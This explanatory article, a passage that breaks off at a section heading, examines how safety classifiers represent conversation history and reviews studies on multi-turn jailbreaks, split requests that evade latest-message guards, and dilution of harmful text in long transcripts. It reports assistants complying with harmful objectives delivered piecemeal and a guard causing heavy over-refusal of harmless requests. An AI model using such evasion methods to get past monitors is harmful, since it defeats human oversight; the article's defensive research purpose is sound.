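# Representing dialogue context for safety classification: full transcripts, windows and compressed state

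## What does a harm classifier see of a conversation?

A harm classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that labels a message or a conversation as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The policy is usually a list of categories, such as violence or privacy violations, with a description of what belongs in each. For example, Llama Guard, a family of open models from Meta, checks messages from the user or the assistant against a fixed taxonomy of unsafe content. Companies that offer AI assistants run harm classifiers alongside the large language model that writes the replies, and use the labels to block a request, stop a reply or send the conversation to a human reviewer.

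A conversation is a series of turns, each of which is one message from the user or the assistant. The transcript is the full text so far, with the speakers marked. Some harmful aims show only when several turns are read together. This is called distributed intent, and how well a classifier can detect it depends on how much of the transcript it receives and in what form.

Two invented ten-turn conversations are identical word for word except for turn 1. The user writes the odd-numbered turns and the assistant the even-numbered ones. In the first conversation, an angry man writes in turn 1 that his former partner has cut off contact and hidden her address. In the second, which is harmless, turn 1 is about a surprise visit to a sister. The assistant answers in turn 2 with a neutral sentence and an offer of help. The user then asks how location sharing between phones works (turn 3), whether sports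 centres publish their class timetables (turn 5), which trains run to a certain town (turn 7) and where to stay there overnight (turn 9). The assistant's replies are short and ordinary.

None of these messages alone breaks a typical policy. But after the angry opening, the later questions suggest a man trying to find a woman who does not want him to, and a policy on stalking would call for at least a closer look. Comparing the conversation with its twin controls for everything else. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, built a test set on the same idea. Every conversation has eight user turns, and each risky one has a benign twin on the same topic. They chose this design because of a flaw in CoSafe, an older collection they also used. In CoSafe, every conversation in which the risk builds up gradually has three user turns, while every conversation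 in the comparison group of direct attacks has one, so a program that merely counts turns can separate the two groups perfectly.

### Where the classifier runs

A classifier can run before the assistant replies, during the reply, or afterwards. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming guard model that runs before and during the reply. The system sends the user's prompt to the assistant and the guard at the same time. The guard labels the prompt, and the surrounding software uses that label to continue or interrupt the conversation. If the conversation continues, the guard labels each token (a word or piece of one) of the reply as the assistant produces it.

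*PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, points out that a verdict issued after the last token cannot withdraw text the user has already read, which is a reason to check during generation. Its guard reads the assistant model's internal activations instead of running a second large model over the text, and on a model of about 120 billion parameters it added between 0.82% and 2.26% to total serving time. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that single tokens carry only fragments of meaning, so token-by-token checks give unstable verdicts and many false alarms. It checks whole sentences and releases each one only after it passes. This argument favors the paper's own method, but the arithmetic of repeated checks, worked out below, also supports it.

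Later review can take as long as it needs and use the complete conversation. It suits material already in circulation. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies picture stories whose hateful meaning emerges only over several prompts. It recommends monitoring during generation and analyzing the finished story as a second layer.

The timing of the check limits what the classifier can receive, whatever its design. In a ten-turn conversation, a check before the reply to turn 9 can use only the first nine turns, while a reviewer the next morning can read all ten.

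### One turn or the whole conversation

A harm classifier's label may apply to a single turn or to the whole conversation, and this choice is separate from how much the classifier reads. For example, *TRACE* (2026) adapts Llama Guard 3 to read the full conversation but label only the last message, with an instruction to consider where the user's requests are heading. A message that looks benign alone can then count as unsafe because of what came before it.

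Researchers often compute a conversation label from turn scores. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), for example, has a model score each of the assistant's turns from 1 to 5 and takes the highest score as the score of the conversation. The rule works well for harm that sits in one reply. It does nothing for distributed intent if each score depends on one turn's text alone, since the maximum of ten low scores is a low score. Mishra and colleagues turn this gap into a definition. A session shows what they call conversational risk accumulation when three things hold:

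- the session as a whole violates the policy;
- every turn, scored from its own text, stays below the turn threshold;
- some scoring function that also receives the earlier turns crosses its own threshold.

The last condition matters more than it seems to, because it leaves out harmful conversations that no function of the text could catch.

Data sets also differ in what they label harmful. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, note that some data sets count every jailbreak attempt, meaning any attempt to make an assistant break its own rules, while others count only the successes. Their own training data count a conversation as a jailbreak when at least one assistant turn contains harmful content that the user obtained by manipulation. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional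 Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by giving each category two labels, one for intent (an attempt to cause or obtain harm) and one for content (harmful material anywhere in the conversation). Intent without content means that someone probed the system and the model refused. Content without intent can come from a retrieved document when nobody asked for harmful material. Both together may point to a guardrail failure, and an ordinary conversation has neither.

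The angry man's conversation fits this scheme a little awkwardly. It has harmful intent but no harmful content, even though the assistant answered every question.

### The formula

Write a conversation as a sequence of turns x₁, x₂, and so on, each with a speaker and a text. After turn t, the system computes

f(φ(x₁, …, xₜ))

Here φ is the context representation, which is whatever the system computes from the transcript and gives to the classifier f. The classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags the conversation when the score reaches a threshold. Six choices of φ cover most designs.

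| Context representation | What φ gives the classifier after turn t |
|---|---|
| Latest turn | xₜ alone |
| Recent-turn window | the last k turns (or tokens), with everything earlier dropped |
| Full transcript | x₁ to xₜ with speakers marked |
| Running summary | a short text, rewritten after each turn from the previous summary and xₜ |
| Recurrent state | a fixed-size vector of numbers, which a trained network updates from its previous value and xₜ |
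| Intent estimate | an explicit, readable record of what the user seems to want and how likely it is to be harmful |

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes current defences as depending only on the latest user message and the reply just before it. The system it proposes keeps a recurrent state and also passes the current turn's vector directly to the final classifier, so that a blatant request in one message is not lost in the state.

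The name of a design can be misleading about its φ. Hu and colleagues present a conversation-level detector that relates turns to each other across the conversation, but it truncates each turn to 256 tokens and keeps only the most recent 24 turns. Their test conversations have up to 102 turns, so for the longest ones φ is a recent-turn window, though a large one. Another system in their comparison, called "Concatenation", receives only four turns.

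### When two conversations look the same

If φ maps two conversations to the same value, no classifier f that takes only that value as input can distinguish them. The classifier receives the same input both times, so it returns the same output, or the same output probabilities if it is randomized. More parameters or better training data for f cannot change this, because φ has already discarded the difference between the conversations.

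At turn 9, the latest turn in both example conversations is the same question about a place to stay, so a classifier that receives only that turn must treat the man and his harmless counterpart alike. A classifier with a five-turn window must do the same, because turns 5 to 9 are also identical and the angry opening in turn 1 left the window at turn 6. The full transcripts differ. The running summary, the recurrent state and the intent estimate differ only if some trace of turn 1 has survived every update since, because each is updated one turn at a time and the update at turn 9 can use only turn 9 and the state saved after turn 8.

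La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, formalize the principle by modeling a conversation as a game between an attacker, who knows the aim, and a defender, who does not and must answer or refuse each prompt. The defender's observation map plays the role of φ, and "histories with the same observation are indistinguishable." The paper calls a prompt an ambiguous fragment if it looks innocuous by itself but is useful to answer in one context and completes a harmful whole in another. Theorem 4.1 states that once such a prompt exists, no defender who sees only the current prompt can guarantee both zero failures and some helpfulness to the benign user. Such a defender answers with the same probability in both contexts, so zero failures requires never answering, which leaves the benign user without help. The same reasoning applies to any fixed window, since the turn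 that separates the contexts can always lie just before the window.

This worst-case theorem shows that such conversations can defeat a bounded window, but not how common they are in real traffic.

A representation can discard nearly everything, provided it never gives the same value to a conversation in which answering is safe and one in which answering can lead to harm. La Malfa and colleagues call a compressed state with this property exactly safety-separating. They prove that, under further assumptions, a defender with such a state achieves zero failures and still helps benign users. These assumptions include that constant refusal is always safe and that the same answer can help benign users who end up in the same state. For the example pair, a single yes-or-no entry recording whether the user has said that somebody is hiding from him would be enough. But the designer has to choose what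 to keep at turn 1, before anyone knows that turn 9 will be about a place to stay.

A classifier can tell two conversations apart only if φ gives them different values, but different values don't guarantee that it will. A classifier can have the decisive sentence in its input and still miss it, and detection often drops when a harmful passage makes up a small share of a long input, an effect called dilution. Even the full transcript may not show whether a user is malicious. In the game La Malfa and colleagues describe, the same sequence of prompts may come from a benign user or a malicious one, and no representation of the text can distinguish two users who typed the same words.

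### Measuring a classifier

The usual measures are calculated from four counts: harmful cases the classifier flags (true positives), harmful cases it misses (false negatives), harmless cases it flags (false positives) and harmless cases it passes (true negatives). *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) reports all four for a detector based on text patterns, which flagged 534 of 588 harmful conversations and 121 of 10,066 harmless ones.

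- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags: 534/588, or 90.8%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 534/(534 + 121), or 81.5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): here 85.9%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags: 121/10,066, or 1.20%.

Precision and F1 depend on how common harm is in the test set, unlike recall and the false-positive rate. In this set, 5.5% of conversations were harmful. If the same detector ran on traffic in which one conversation in a thousand is harmful, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it would catch about 91 of the 100 harmful conversations in every 100,000 and flag about 1,200 harmless ones. Precision would fall to 7% and F1 to 13%. F1 scores are therefore hard to compare between test sets with different proportions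 of harmful conversations.

All four measures also depend on the threshold, but ROC-AUC does not. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold is lowered. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. On a test set made only of pairs like the man and his twin, a classifier restricted to the latest turn would give both members of each pair the same score. Its ROC-AUC would be exactly 0.5, and its recall would equal its false-positive rate at every threshold.

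Classifiers with similarly high ROC-AUCs can differ greatly in practice. Hu and colleagues compared their full model with a version that only averages the vectors of the individual turns. The ROC-AUCs were 98.66% and 96.02%, but at the threshold they used, the full model had a recall of 92.06% and a false-positive rate of 2.82%, compared with 75.56% and 4.62% for the averaging version.

### False alarms over repeated checks

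Published false-positive rates usually describe one verdict per conversation, but a live system may check after every turn, and each check is another chance to flag a harmless conversation. If the false-positive rate per check is p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5% and n = 40, about 18% of harmless conversations would be flagged at least once. To keep that figure at 0.5%, the rate per check would have to be about 0.0125%.

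In practice, the checks are not independent. When the classifier rereads the transcript after each turn, successive inputs overlap heavily, so a conversation that passes at turn 20 will probably pass at turn 21. If all forty verdicts always agreed, only 0.5% of harmless conversations would be flagged. The 18% figure therefore shows that false positives can accumulate, but it doesn't predict the actual rate. Measuring that rate for a given φ requires running the classifier turn by turn over complete harmless conversations. Scoring every token adds many more checks, but the inputs to neighbouring checks overlap even more.

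### What reading costs

Suppose a classifier runs after every turn of a 40-turn conversation, with 300 tokens per turn. If it reads only the latest turn each time, it reads 40 × 300 = 12,000 tokens in total. With a five-turn window, the first four checks read one, two, three and four turns, and the remaining 36 read five each, for a total of 190 turns, or 57,000 tokens. With the full transcript, the checks read 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 turns, or 246,000 tokens, more than twenty times as many as with the latest turn alone. In all three cases, the classifier must also read the policy text at every check, which adds to these totals.

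If a classifier rereads the full transcript at every turn, the total number of tokens it processes grows with the square of the number of turns, so doubling the length of a conversation nearly quadruples the total. A fixed-size representation, such as a recurrent state, avoids this because each check processes only the new turn and the state. Computation inside the model also grows steeply with the length of the input, because every token interacts with every other one in a standard transformer, the type of network behind most of these classifiers. Hu and colleagues calculate that 24 turns of 256 tokens produce nearly 38 million token pairs per layer.

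Most of the processing is repeated, however. The check after turn 40 begins with the same 39 turns, in the same order, that the check after turn 39 already processed. With prefix caching, the server stores the intermediate results for the beginning of an input and reuses them when a new input starts with exactly the same tokens. In the example, only 12,000 tokens are new, and the other 234,000 come from the cache.

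The saving depends on the price of cached tokens. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that on most Claude models, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price and writing one costs 1.25 times the normal price. At those prices, the full transcript costs as much as 38,400 ordinary tokens (12,000 × 1.25 + 234,000 × 0.1), less than a sixth of the cost without caching.

Two conditions can invalidate this calculation. Inputs below a minimum length are not cached, and the minimum is 4,096 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that a designer might pick for this job. Without a long policy text in front to help reach that length, the first 13 checks would be charged at full price and the total would be about 63,000. The cache also expires after five minutes without use, and people often pause for longer than that mid-conversation. If every pause were longer, each check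 would write the whole transcript to the cache again and the total would exceed 300,000, which is worse than not caching. A one-hour lifetime is available, with writes charged at twice the normal price.

A sliding window gets almost none of this benefit. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, from the documentation of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, explains that vLLM identifies each stored block by its own tokens and all the tokens before it. When turn 6 arrives, a five-turn window drops turn 1. The classifier has just processed four of the five turns now in the window, but the text before each of them has changed, so none of their stored blocks match. Only the fixed policy text at the start can be reused. The window therefore still costs close to the full price for its 57,000 tokens, and at Anthropic's usual rates, with short pauses and a low minimum length, the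 full transcript costs less.

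## Does a classifier need the earlier turns at all?

The simplest classifier judges only the latest message. It reads each turn once and needs no stored conversation, and researchers can train it on large collections of single labeled messages. It also avoids errors from stale context. If the angry man in the example calms down and asks for a soup recipe, this classifier judges only the recipe request, while one that rereads his opening message may keep flagging him. Harmless text from earlier turns also cannot make a blatant request harder to detect.

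The drawback is that the classifier must treat the man and his harmless twin alike at turn 9. How much this matters depends on how often earlier text changes the correct label, which researchers first measured on comments in online discussions.

### Research on toxic comments

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 randomly chosen comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment. The other also saw the comment before it and the title of the discussion. The groups' labels differed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labelled toxic only with context, and four only without it. The researchers then tested a range of classifiers on a larger collection and found no evidence that context helped. For example, adding the previous comment to the input of Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google, raised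 its ROC-AUC from 79.3% to 81.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They argued that comments whose label depends on context are too rare for a classifier to learn from, and too rare to affect its score much.

The 5.2% is a share of all comments, though, and most comments are not toxic with or without context. The workers who saw the context labeled 16 comments toxic, and the other group labeled only seven of those toxic. A classifier that reproduced the no-context labels perfectly would therefore have 94.8% accuracy but only 44% recall against the with-context labels. High accuracy can hide most of the cases where context matters, although these counts are very small and some of the differences may be ordinary disagreement between two groups of people.

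Later studies disagree on how many labels change, and in which direction. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, compared labels for 10,000 posts with and without the previous post, and 94.7% of the toxic-or-not labels stayed the same. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets with and without the earlier tweets. The share labeled abusive fell from 18% to 10% when workers saw the earlier tweets, often because these revealed a joke between friends. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, found that 38.3% of judgments changed when people saw the previous comment. A higher figure is not surprising, because they found their Reddit comments by searching for hate words and used three labels (hate, counter-hate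 and neutral) instead of two.

When annotators change a label after seeing the earlier turns, the new label is not always right. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, went through the 1,070 tweets in Menini's data whose label had changed. One of them judged that context had been necessary in 55% of these cases. In 21%, the workers had simply made a mistake when they labelled the tweet without context, and in 10% they made a mistake with it, possibly because the earlier tweets misled them. The remaining 14% were unclear either way. Stale or distracting context may therefore be a problem for human judges as well as classifiers.

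The results for classifiers depend on how many context-dependent cases the test set contains. Xenos and colleagues found that adding the previous post reduced Perspective's error only on posts where seeing that post had changed the share of annotators who saw toxicity by at least 20 percentage points. Yu, Blanco and Hong got a small gain from context on their hate-word sample, 0.02 to 0.03 in average F1. Menini and colleagues report a drop in F1 from 0.893 to about 0.76 with context, but the two scores are measured against different labels, so the drop doesn't show that context made the classifier worse. The workers who saw single tweets mostly labeled the ones with swear words abusive, which is an easy pattern for a classifier to learn. The correlation between swear words and the abusive label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it.

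### Intent and reference

A classifier can use earlier turns to work out what words such as "it", "that" and "there" refer to, and as evidence of what the user intends to do with the answer.

Much of the older research is about working out what a comment refers to. In an example from Xenos and colleagues, "Keep the hell out" looks abusive until one knows that the previous poster had asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". Yu, Blanco and Hong found that 48% of the errors fixed by adding context involved comments that lacked necessary information, such as what the writer was referring to.

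In the running example, the user asks at turn 9 where to stay "there" overnight. A classifier that receives only this message lacks both turn 7, which identifies the town, and the angry message in turn 1. Of the two, only the angry message makes the question more suspicious.

Suppose the user adds at turn 11, "Would she notice if I turned it on?" By itself, this could be about a porch light. If "it" is the location sharing on her phone mentioned in turn 3, the user is asking about secretly tracking a woman. A stalking policy would cover that whether she is the man's former partner or, in the other conversation, the sister, so the classifier doesn't need the angry opening.

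A classifier doesn't need earlier turns to recognize a blatant request in a single message. When it does need them, a designer can find out why by replacing each word like "it" or "that" with what it refers to. If the rewritten message breaks the policy, the classifier lacked only the reference. If the message is still harmless but the conversation is not, the classifier lacked evidence of intent.

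A classifier can still read only the latest message if the system first rewrites that message to spell out what it refers to in earlier turns. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tried a similar step with the assistant in *CoSafe*, using 1,400 dialogues whose final question mentions its subject only indirectly. They instructed the assistant to work out the references and rewrite the question before answering. The share of harmful replies fell from 13.5% to 9.7% for ChatGLM3 and from 15.3% to 12.9% for Mistral, but both models became slightly less helpful.

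Indirect wording did not always make the assistants less safe, however. Compared with direct questions, it raised the share of harmful replies from 14.5% to 39.4% for LLaMA2 but lowered it from 34.9% to 11% for LLaMA3. The researchers explain this partly by the extra turns, which they say let a model recognize the harm. Rewriting works less well for evidence of intent, because no word in "where can I stay there overnight?" points back to turn 1.

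### Why a split request is different

The findings about comments may not carry over to a user who splits up a harmful request. In a comment thread, the previous comment usually comes from somebody else, and the label describes how offensive one comment is. The user splitting a request writes all the parts, and each can be polite. The man's later questions contain nothing a toxicity classifier would flag, with or without the preceding turn.

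Random samples also give little evidence about people who are trying to avoid detection. The people who wrote those Wikipedia comments had no reason to hide anything from a classifier that reads one message at a time. A user who does have a reason can make every message look harmless, so cases that depend on earlier turns, though rare among ordinary comments, may be common among the conversations a harm classifier most needs to catch. Pavlopoulos and colleagues list random sampling and the use of a single previous comment as limitations of their work.

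*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reviews known multi-turn attacks, including a collection of 537 conversations written by people, and concludes that a detector must take the dialogue history into account. The review shows that such attacks exist, but not how much a classifier gains from the history. Measuring that gain requires scoring the same conversations with and without the earlier turns.

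### The same conversations with and without history

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, did this with a detector called JDPI. It uses an encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector. The researchers first train the encoder on labeled examples so that harmful texts end up close together and away from harmless ones (contrastive learning). They then group the vectors of each class into clusters and keep the center of each cluster as a prototype. For a new text, JDPI measures the distance d_h to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b to the nearest harmless one, and computes the score

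p = exp(−d_h/T) / (exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T))

where T is a constant that controls how sharply the score reacts to a difference between the distances. The score is above 0.5 when the nearest harmful prototype is closer than the nearest harmless one. JDPI flags the text when the score reaches a threshold chosen on separate validation data.

The test set has 896 conversations that contain only the user's messages. In the 63.39% that are harmful, the instructions are disguised and spread over several turns. About half of the others use harmful-sounding words but have a harmless goal. At each user turn, JDPI scored either the current message alone or all the user's messages so far.

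Qiu and Li used an any-turn rule, which flags a conversation if the detector flags it at any turn. This rule makes harmful conversations easier to catch, but it also makes false alarms more likely because a harmless conversation has to pass the check at every turn.

| Input to JDPI | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 77.23% | 93.66% | 51.22% |
| All user messages so far | 89.29% | 95.77% | 21.95% |

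The history reduced false alarms from 168 conversations to 72 and missed harmful conversations from 36 to 24. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms, contrary to the usual view that history helps mainly by exposing hidden harm. A message with alarming words can look harmful on its own but harmless once the user's goal is clear.

Some of the gain may come from giving the detector the kind of input it was tuned for, rather than from the context itself. Qiu and Li chose the threshold using complete prompts, in which the whole request is in one message, and a conversation's accumulated messages resemble such a prompt more than a single fragment does. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. It also compares only one message with all of them, so it cannot show whether a few recent turns would have been enough.

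Qiu and Li ran the same test on a conventional classifier that uses the same encoder. It flagged every conversation with both kinds of input, so its recall and false-positive rate were both 100%. Its accuracy was 63.39% both times, which is the share of harmful conversations in the test set. This result shows nothing about context, because the classifier gave the same answer to everything. For the same reason, JDPI's lead of 25.9 percentage points over this classifier is weak evidence of which method uses history better. The classifier's threshold was also chosen on complete prompts, and it might have distinguished some of the conversations with a threshold chosen for single turns.

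### One objective in one query or over a conversation

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, tested assistants instead of classifiers. Their benchmark, HarmAmp, draws on existing collections of harmful requests and keeps those that need real help from a model, aim at a usable product and divide naturally into at least three steps. Where possible, a language model rewrote requests that failed these criteria. The researchers wrote a plan with several steps for each request, and another language model played the user and followed the plan, basing each question on the assistant's previous answers. They compared this with putting the whole request into one query. The harm score is the share of cases in which the assistant produced harmful content, as judged by WildGuard, an open guard model.

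| Assistant | One query | Simulated conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 13 of the 132 objectives succeeded in one query and 114 in a conversation. The gap would probably be smaller for harmful requests in general, because the researchers selected objectives that divide into steps. A conversation also gives the assistant several chances to write something harmful instead of one, and simulated users who follow a plan may behave differently from real ones. Still, GPT-5-mini, which never complied when asked in one query, produced harmful content in 19 conversations.

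The scores show that an assistant can refuse a direct request yet comply when the same request is made in pieces, even though it can see the whole conversation. They do not directly measure what a latest-message classifier would miss, since some of the separate steps may be plainly harmful.

Guo and colleagues also added guard models that received the full dialogue history at every turn, and inserted a warning into the assistant's instructions whenever a guard flagged something. With Llama Guard 3 checking the user's messages, Llama-3.1-8B's harm score fell from 86.36% to 61.36%. GPT-oss-safeguard, an open guard model from OpenAI, lowered it to 29.55%, but the assistant then refused 55.48% of harmless requests, compared with 8.90% without a guard. TrajSafe, a monitor that the researchers trained on simulated conversations to steer the assistant's replies, lowered it to 9.85%, with 11.64%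 of harmless requests refused. No guard read only the latest message, so the study does not show how much the history contributed. All of them, including TrajSafe, had access to the same conversation so far, so the differences between them come from the models, their training and how they intervene.

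## What happens to detection when the whole transcript is read?

A classifier that reads the full transcript still has the angry man's opening message in its input at turn 9, and would at turn 99. But dilution can make it miss the message. Most guard models are language models trained on short texts, and their recall can fall steeply when the same harmful passage appears in a longer input.

### One passage in up to 32,768 words

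*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured this decline by placing about 15,200 short passages in neutral text from English Wikipedia. The passages came from 17 public test collections and were already labelled safe or unsafe. The total length ran from 256 to 32,768 words, doubling at each step, and the passage stood at the beginning, at the end or at one of three points in between. To keep harmful material out of the filler, the researchers dropped every piece that any of several guard models flagged. A guard passed the test if it gave the whole text the passage's label.

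Chen and colleagues count 13 models as 15 guards because two versions of Qwen3Guard each appear in two modes. Both versions can answer "controversial", which strict mode treats as unsafe and loose mode treats as safe.

Between the shortest and the longest inputs, average recall on unsafe passages fell by 50.12 percentage points. Average recall on safe passages, meaning the share of harmless texts that the guards labelled safe, fell by only 1.30 points. The averages hide large differences between guards:

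| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 83.73% | 81.27% | 68.91% | 81.12% | 79.94% |
| PolyGuard | 91.86% | 86.95% | 50.32% | 67.19% | 77.81% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.14% | 25.86% | 14.50% | 92.12% | 98.25% |
| WildGuard | 86.36% | 13.73% | 0.09% | 83.75% | 56.94% |

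At 256 words, WildGuard is slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard on both measures. At 4,096 words, WildGuard misses most of the harmful passages, while gpt-oss-safeguard loses less than three points. A benchmark of short messages would not have shown this difference.

WildGuard's drop on safe passages has a separate cause. At the longest length, 39.71% of its outputs were unparseable, meaning they contained no verdict in the expected format. Chen and colleagues counted each of these as wrong, so it became a miss on an unsafe text and a false alarm on a safe one. The four guards with unparseable outputs in at least 6.5% of cases were the only ones whose recall on safe passages fell. The other eleven labelled more texts safe as the input grew, and at 32,768 words one of them, ShieldGemma, labelled everything safe. Average recall on safe passages barely changed because these two effects nearly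 cancelled out. A live system needs a rule for handling unparseable outputs. Treating them as flags would avoid some misses, but with a guard like WildGuard it would send a large share of long, harmless conversations to review.

Encyclopedia articles are an unusual context for a chat message, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six of the guards with 800 of the passages and other kinds of filler. Average recall on unsafe passages fell from 68.7% to 27.3% with real conversations between people and a chatbot as filler, from 83.7% to 49.0% with computer code, and from 71.7% to 38.7% with Chinese Wikipedia text. The chat filler is the closest to a harm classifier's actual job. With it, recall had already fallen to 59.3% at 512 words and 44.0% at 2,048, a length that a conversation of ten medium-sized turns can reach.

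### Length or dilution?

Adding filler makes the input longer and makes the harmful passage a smaller part of it. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built a control by repeating the unsafe passage to fill the whole text, so the length could increase while all of the text remained harmful.

| Input | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
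| One passage in neutral filler | 76.04% | 25.10% | 50.94 points |
| The same passage repeated | 85.41% | 67.50% | 17.91 points |

If the two effects add up, length alone accounts for about a third of the decline and dilution for the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest that the length effect comes from limits on how much text a model can process and from text positions beyond those in its training data. The split is approximate, since hundreds of copies of one harmful passage are also an unusual input.

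A harmful message takes up a smaller share of the transcript as the conversation grows. If the message is 100 words long and turns average 200 words, it makes up 5% of the transcript after 10 turns, 1.25% after 40 and 0.5% after 100. In the tests with neutral filler, the guards caught 73.7% of unsafe prompts and 83.5% of unsafe responses when the passage made up at least half of the input, but 31.7% and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. Inputs with a low share are also the longest, so these figures can't separate the effect of dilution from that of length, but the repeated-passage control can.

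### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues also examined the internals of six of the guards to find out how extra harmless text changes the verdict, and traced the effect in three steps.

The first step is attention. A transformer has many components called attention heads, and each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the input tokens to determine how much each one contributes. The guard's verdict depends on the last token before its answer. In a longer input, less of that token's attention goes to the harmful passage because the same total is spread over more text. Averaged over all heads and layers, the attention to the passage fell by a factor of only 3.0 to 5.1 from the shortest to the longest inputs, while the text became 128 times longer. The guards still attend to the passage far more than to an equal amount of filler, but not enough to make up for the difference in length.

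In the second step, the guard computes one score for the answer "unsafe" and another for "safe". The margin is the "unsafe" score minus the "safe" score. In all six guards, the average margin on unsafe texts was smaller at 32,768 words than at 256.

The third step is the verdict, which is "unsafe" only while the margin is above zero. Suppose, for illustration, that long filler lowers every margin by 2. The guard still flags a blatant passage whose margin drops from 5 to 3, but it labels a borderline passage "safe" when its margin drops from 1 to −1.

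In the control with repeated passages, attention on the harmful text was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, and the margins showed no general decline. Across the six guards and eight lengths, attention, margin and recall also rose and fell together after the researchers controlled for length. They describe this as consistent with the explanation but not proof of cause.

Two interventions provide stronger evidence. On inputs of about 8,000 to 32,000 words, the researchers hid the filler so that only the harmful passage and the fixed template text remained visible. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of random filler visible instead of the passage, recall fell to 24.0%. The guards still flagged about a quarter of the texts when the harmful passage was hidden, so some of the flags on long inputs may have little to do with the passage.

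The second intervention multiplied attention to the harmful passage by eight in the 5% of heads that most strongly favoured it over the filler at every length. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same with randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The selected heads therefore matter, but they are only part of the explanation, because hiding the filler raised recall by 22.4 points.

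The guards also detected unsafe passages better at the beginning or end of the text than in the middle, and the gap reached 30.88 points for user prompts of 16,384 words. In a transcript, a harmful turn halfway through would therefore be easier to miss than one in the opening message or the latest turn.

### How well does the result carry over to conversations?

Other researchers have found similar declines in general-purpose models. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three open models lists of numbered sentences and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. When they added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, both recall and precision fell. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the database company Chroma, tested 18 models on simple question-answering tasks in which only the amount of irrelevant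 text changed. The models' answers became less reliable as the text grew. Martin and Roger (2026), in *Classifier Context Rot*, found that current frontier models used as classifiers miss dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts.

These studies differ on whether position matters. Ghorbanpour and Fraser got the best results when the harmful sentences came first and the worst when they came last, while Chroma found no notable difference between 11 positions. A designer therefore cannot assume that the latest turn is protected from dilution just because it comes last.

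*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that input length is probably not the main reason that added context changes a guard's verdict. The researchers studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. They ran five guards on 6,795 harmful queries, each with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A single passage caused most of the changes, and using up to ten caused few more.

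Dilution could produce the same pattern, though. Each retrieved passage had at least 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. For a 20-word query, the first passage would cut the query's share of the text from 100% to about 11%, and the next nine would only lower it to about 1%. The first passage also changes the input format, so the experiment doesn't show whether the guards reacted to the lower share or to the unfamiliar format.

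All the evidence for dilution in guard models comes from tests in which researchers inserted harmful passages into unrelated text. In a real conversation, the turns around a harmful request are often about the same thing and may make its purpose clearer. Chen and colleagues tested part of this by using filler on the same topic as the harmful passage, and recall was 1.73 to 4.45 points higher than with random filler. She and colleagues found the opposite tendency in most of the guards that checked replies, which changed their verdicts more often with relevant documents than with random ones. Neither test used conversations in which harm developed naturally, and Chen and colleagues list their reliance on synthetic samples as a limitation.

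Mishra and colleagues tested guards on complete multi-turn conversations written by people. Qwen3Guard achieved an ROC-AUC of 0.997, while a one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 achieved 0.695. A good guard can do very well with a full transcript, at least on that collection, but the choice of model makes a large difference.

The result does not contradict *LongGuard*. If long inputs lower the scores of harmful and harmless conversations by the same amount, ROC-AUC stays the same but recall at a fixed threshold drops. In that case, a designer could recover some of the lost recall by lowering the threshold for longer transcripts, which needs only one pass over the text. Chen and colleagues tested two other remedies.

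### Checking the transcript in chunks

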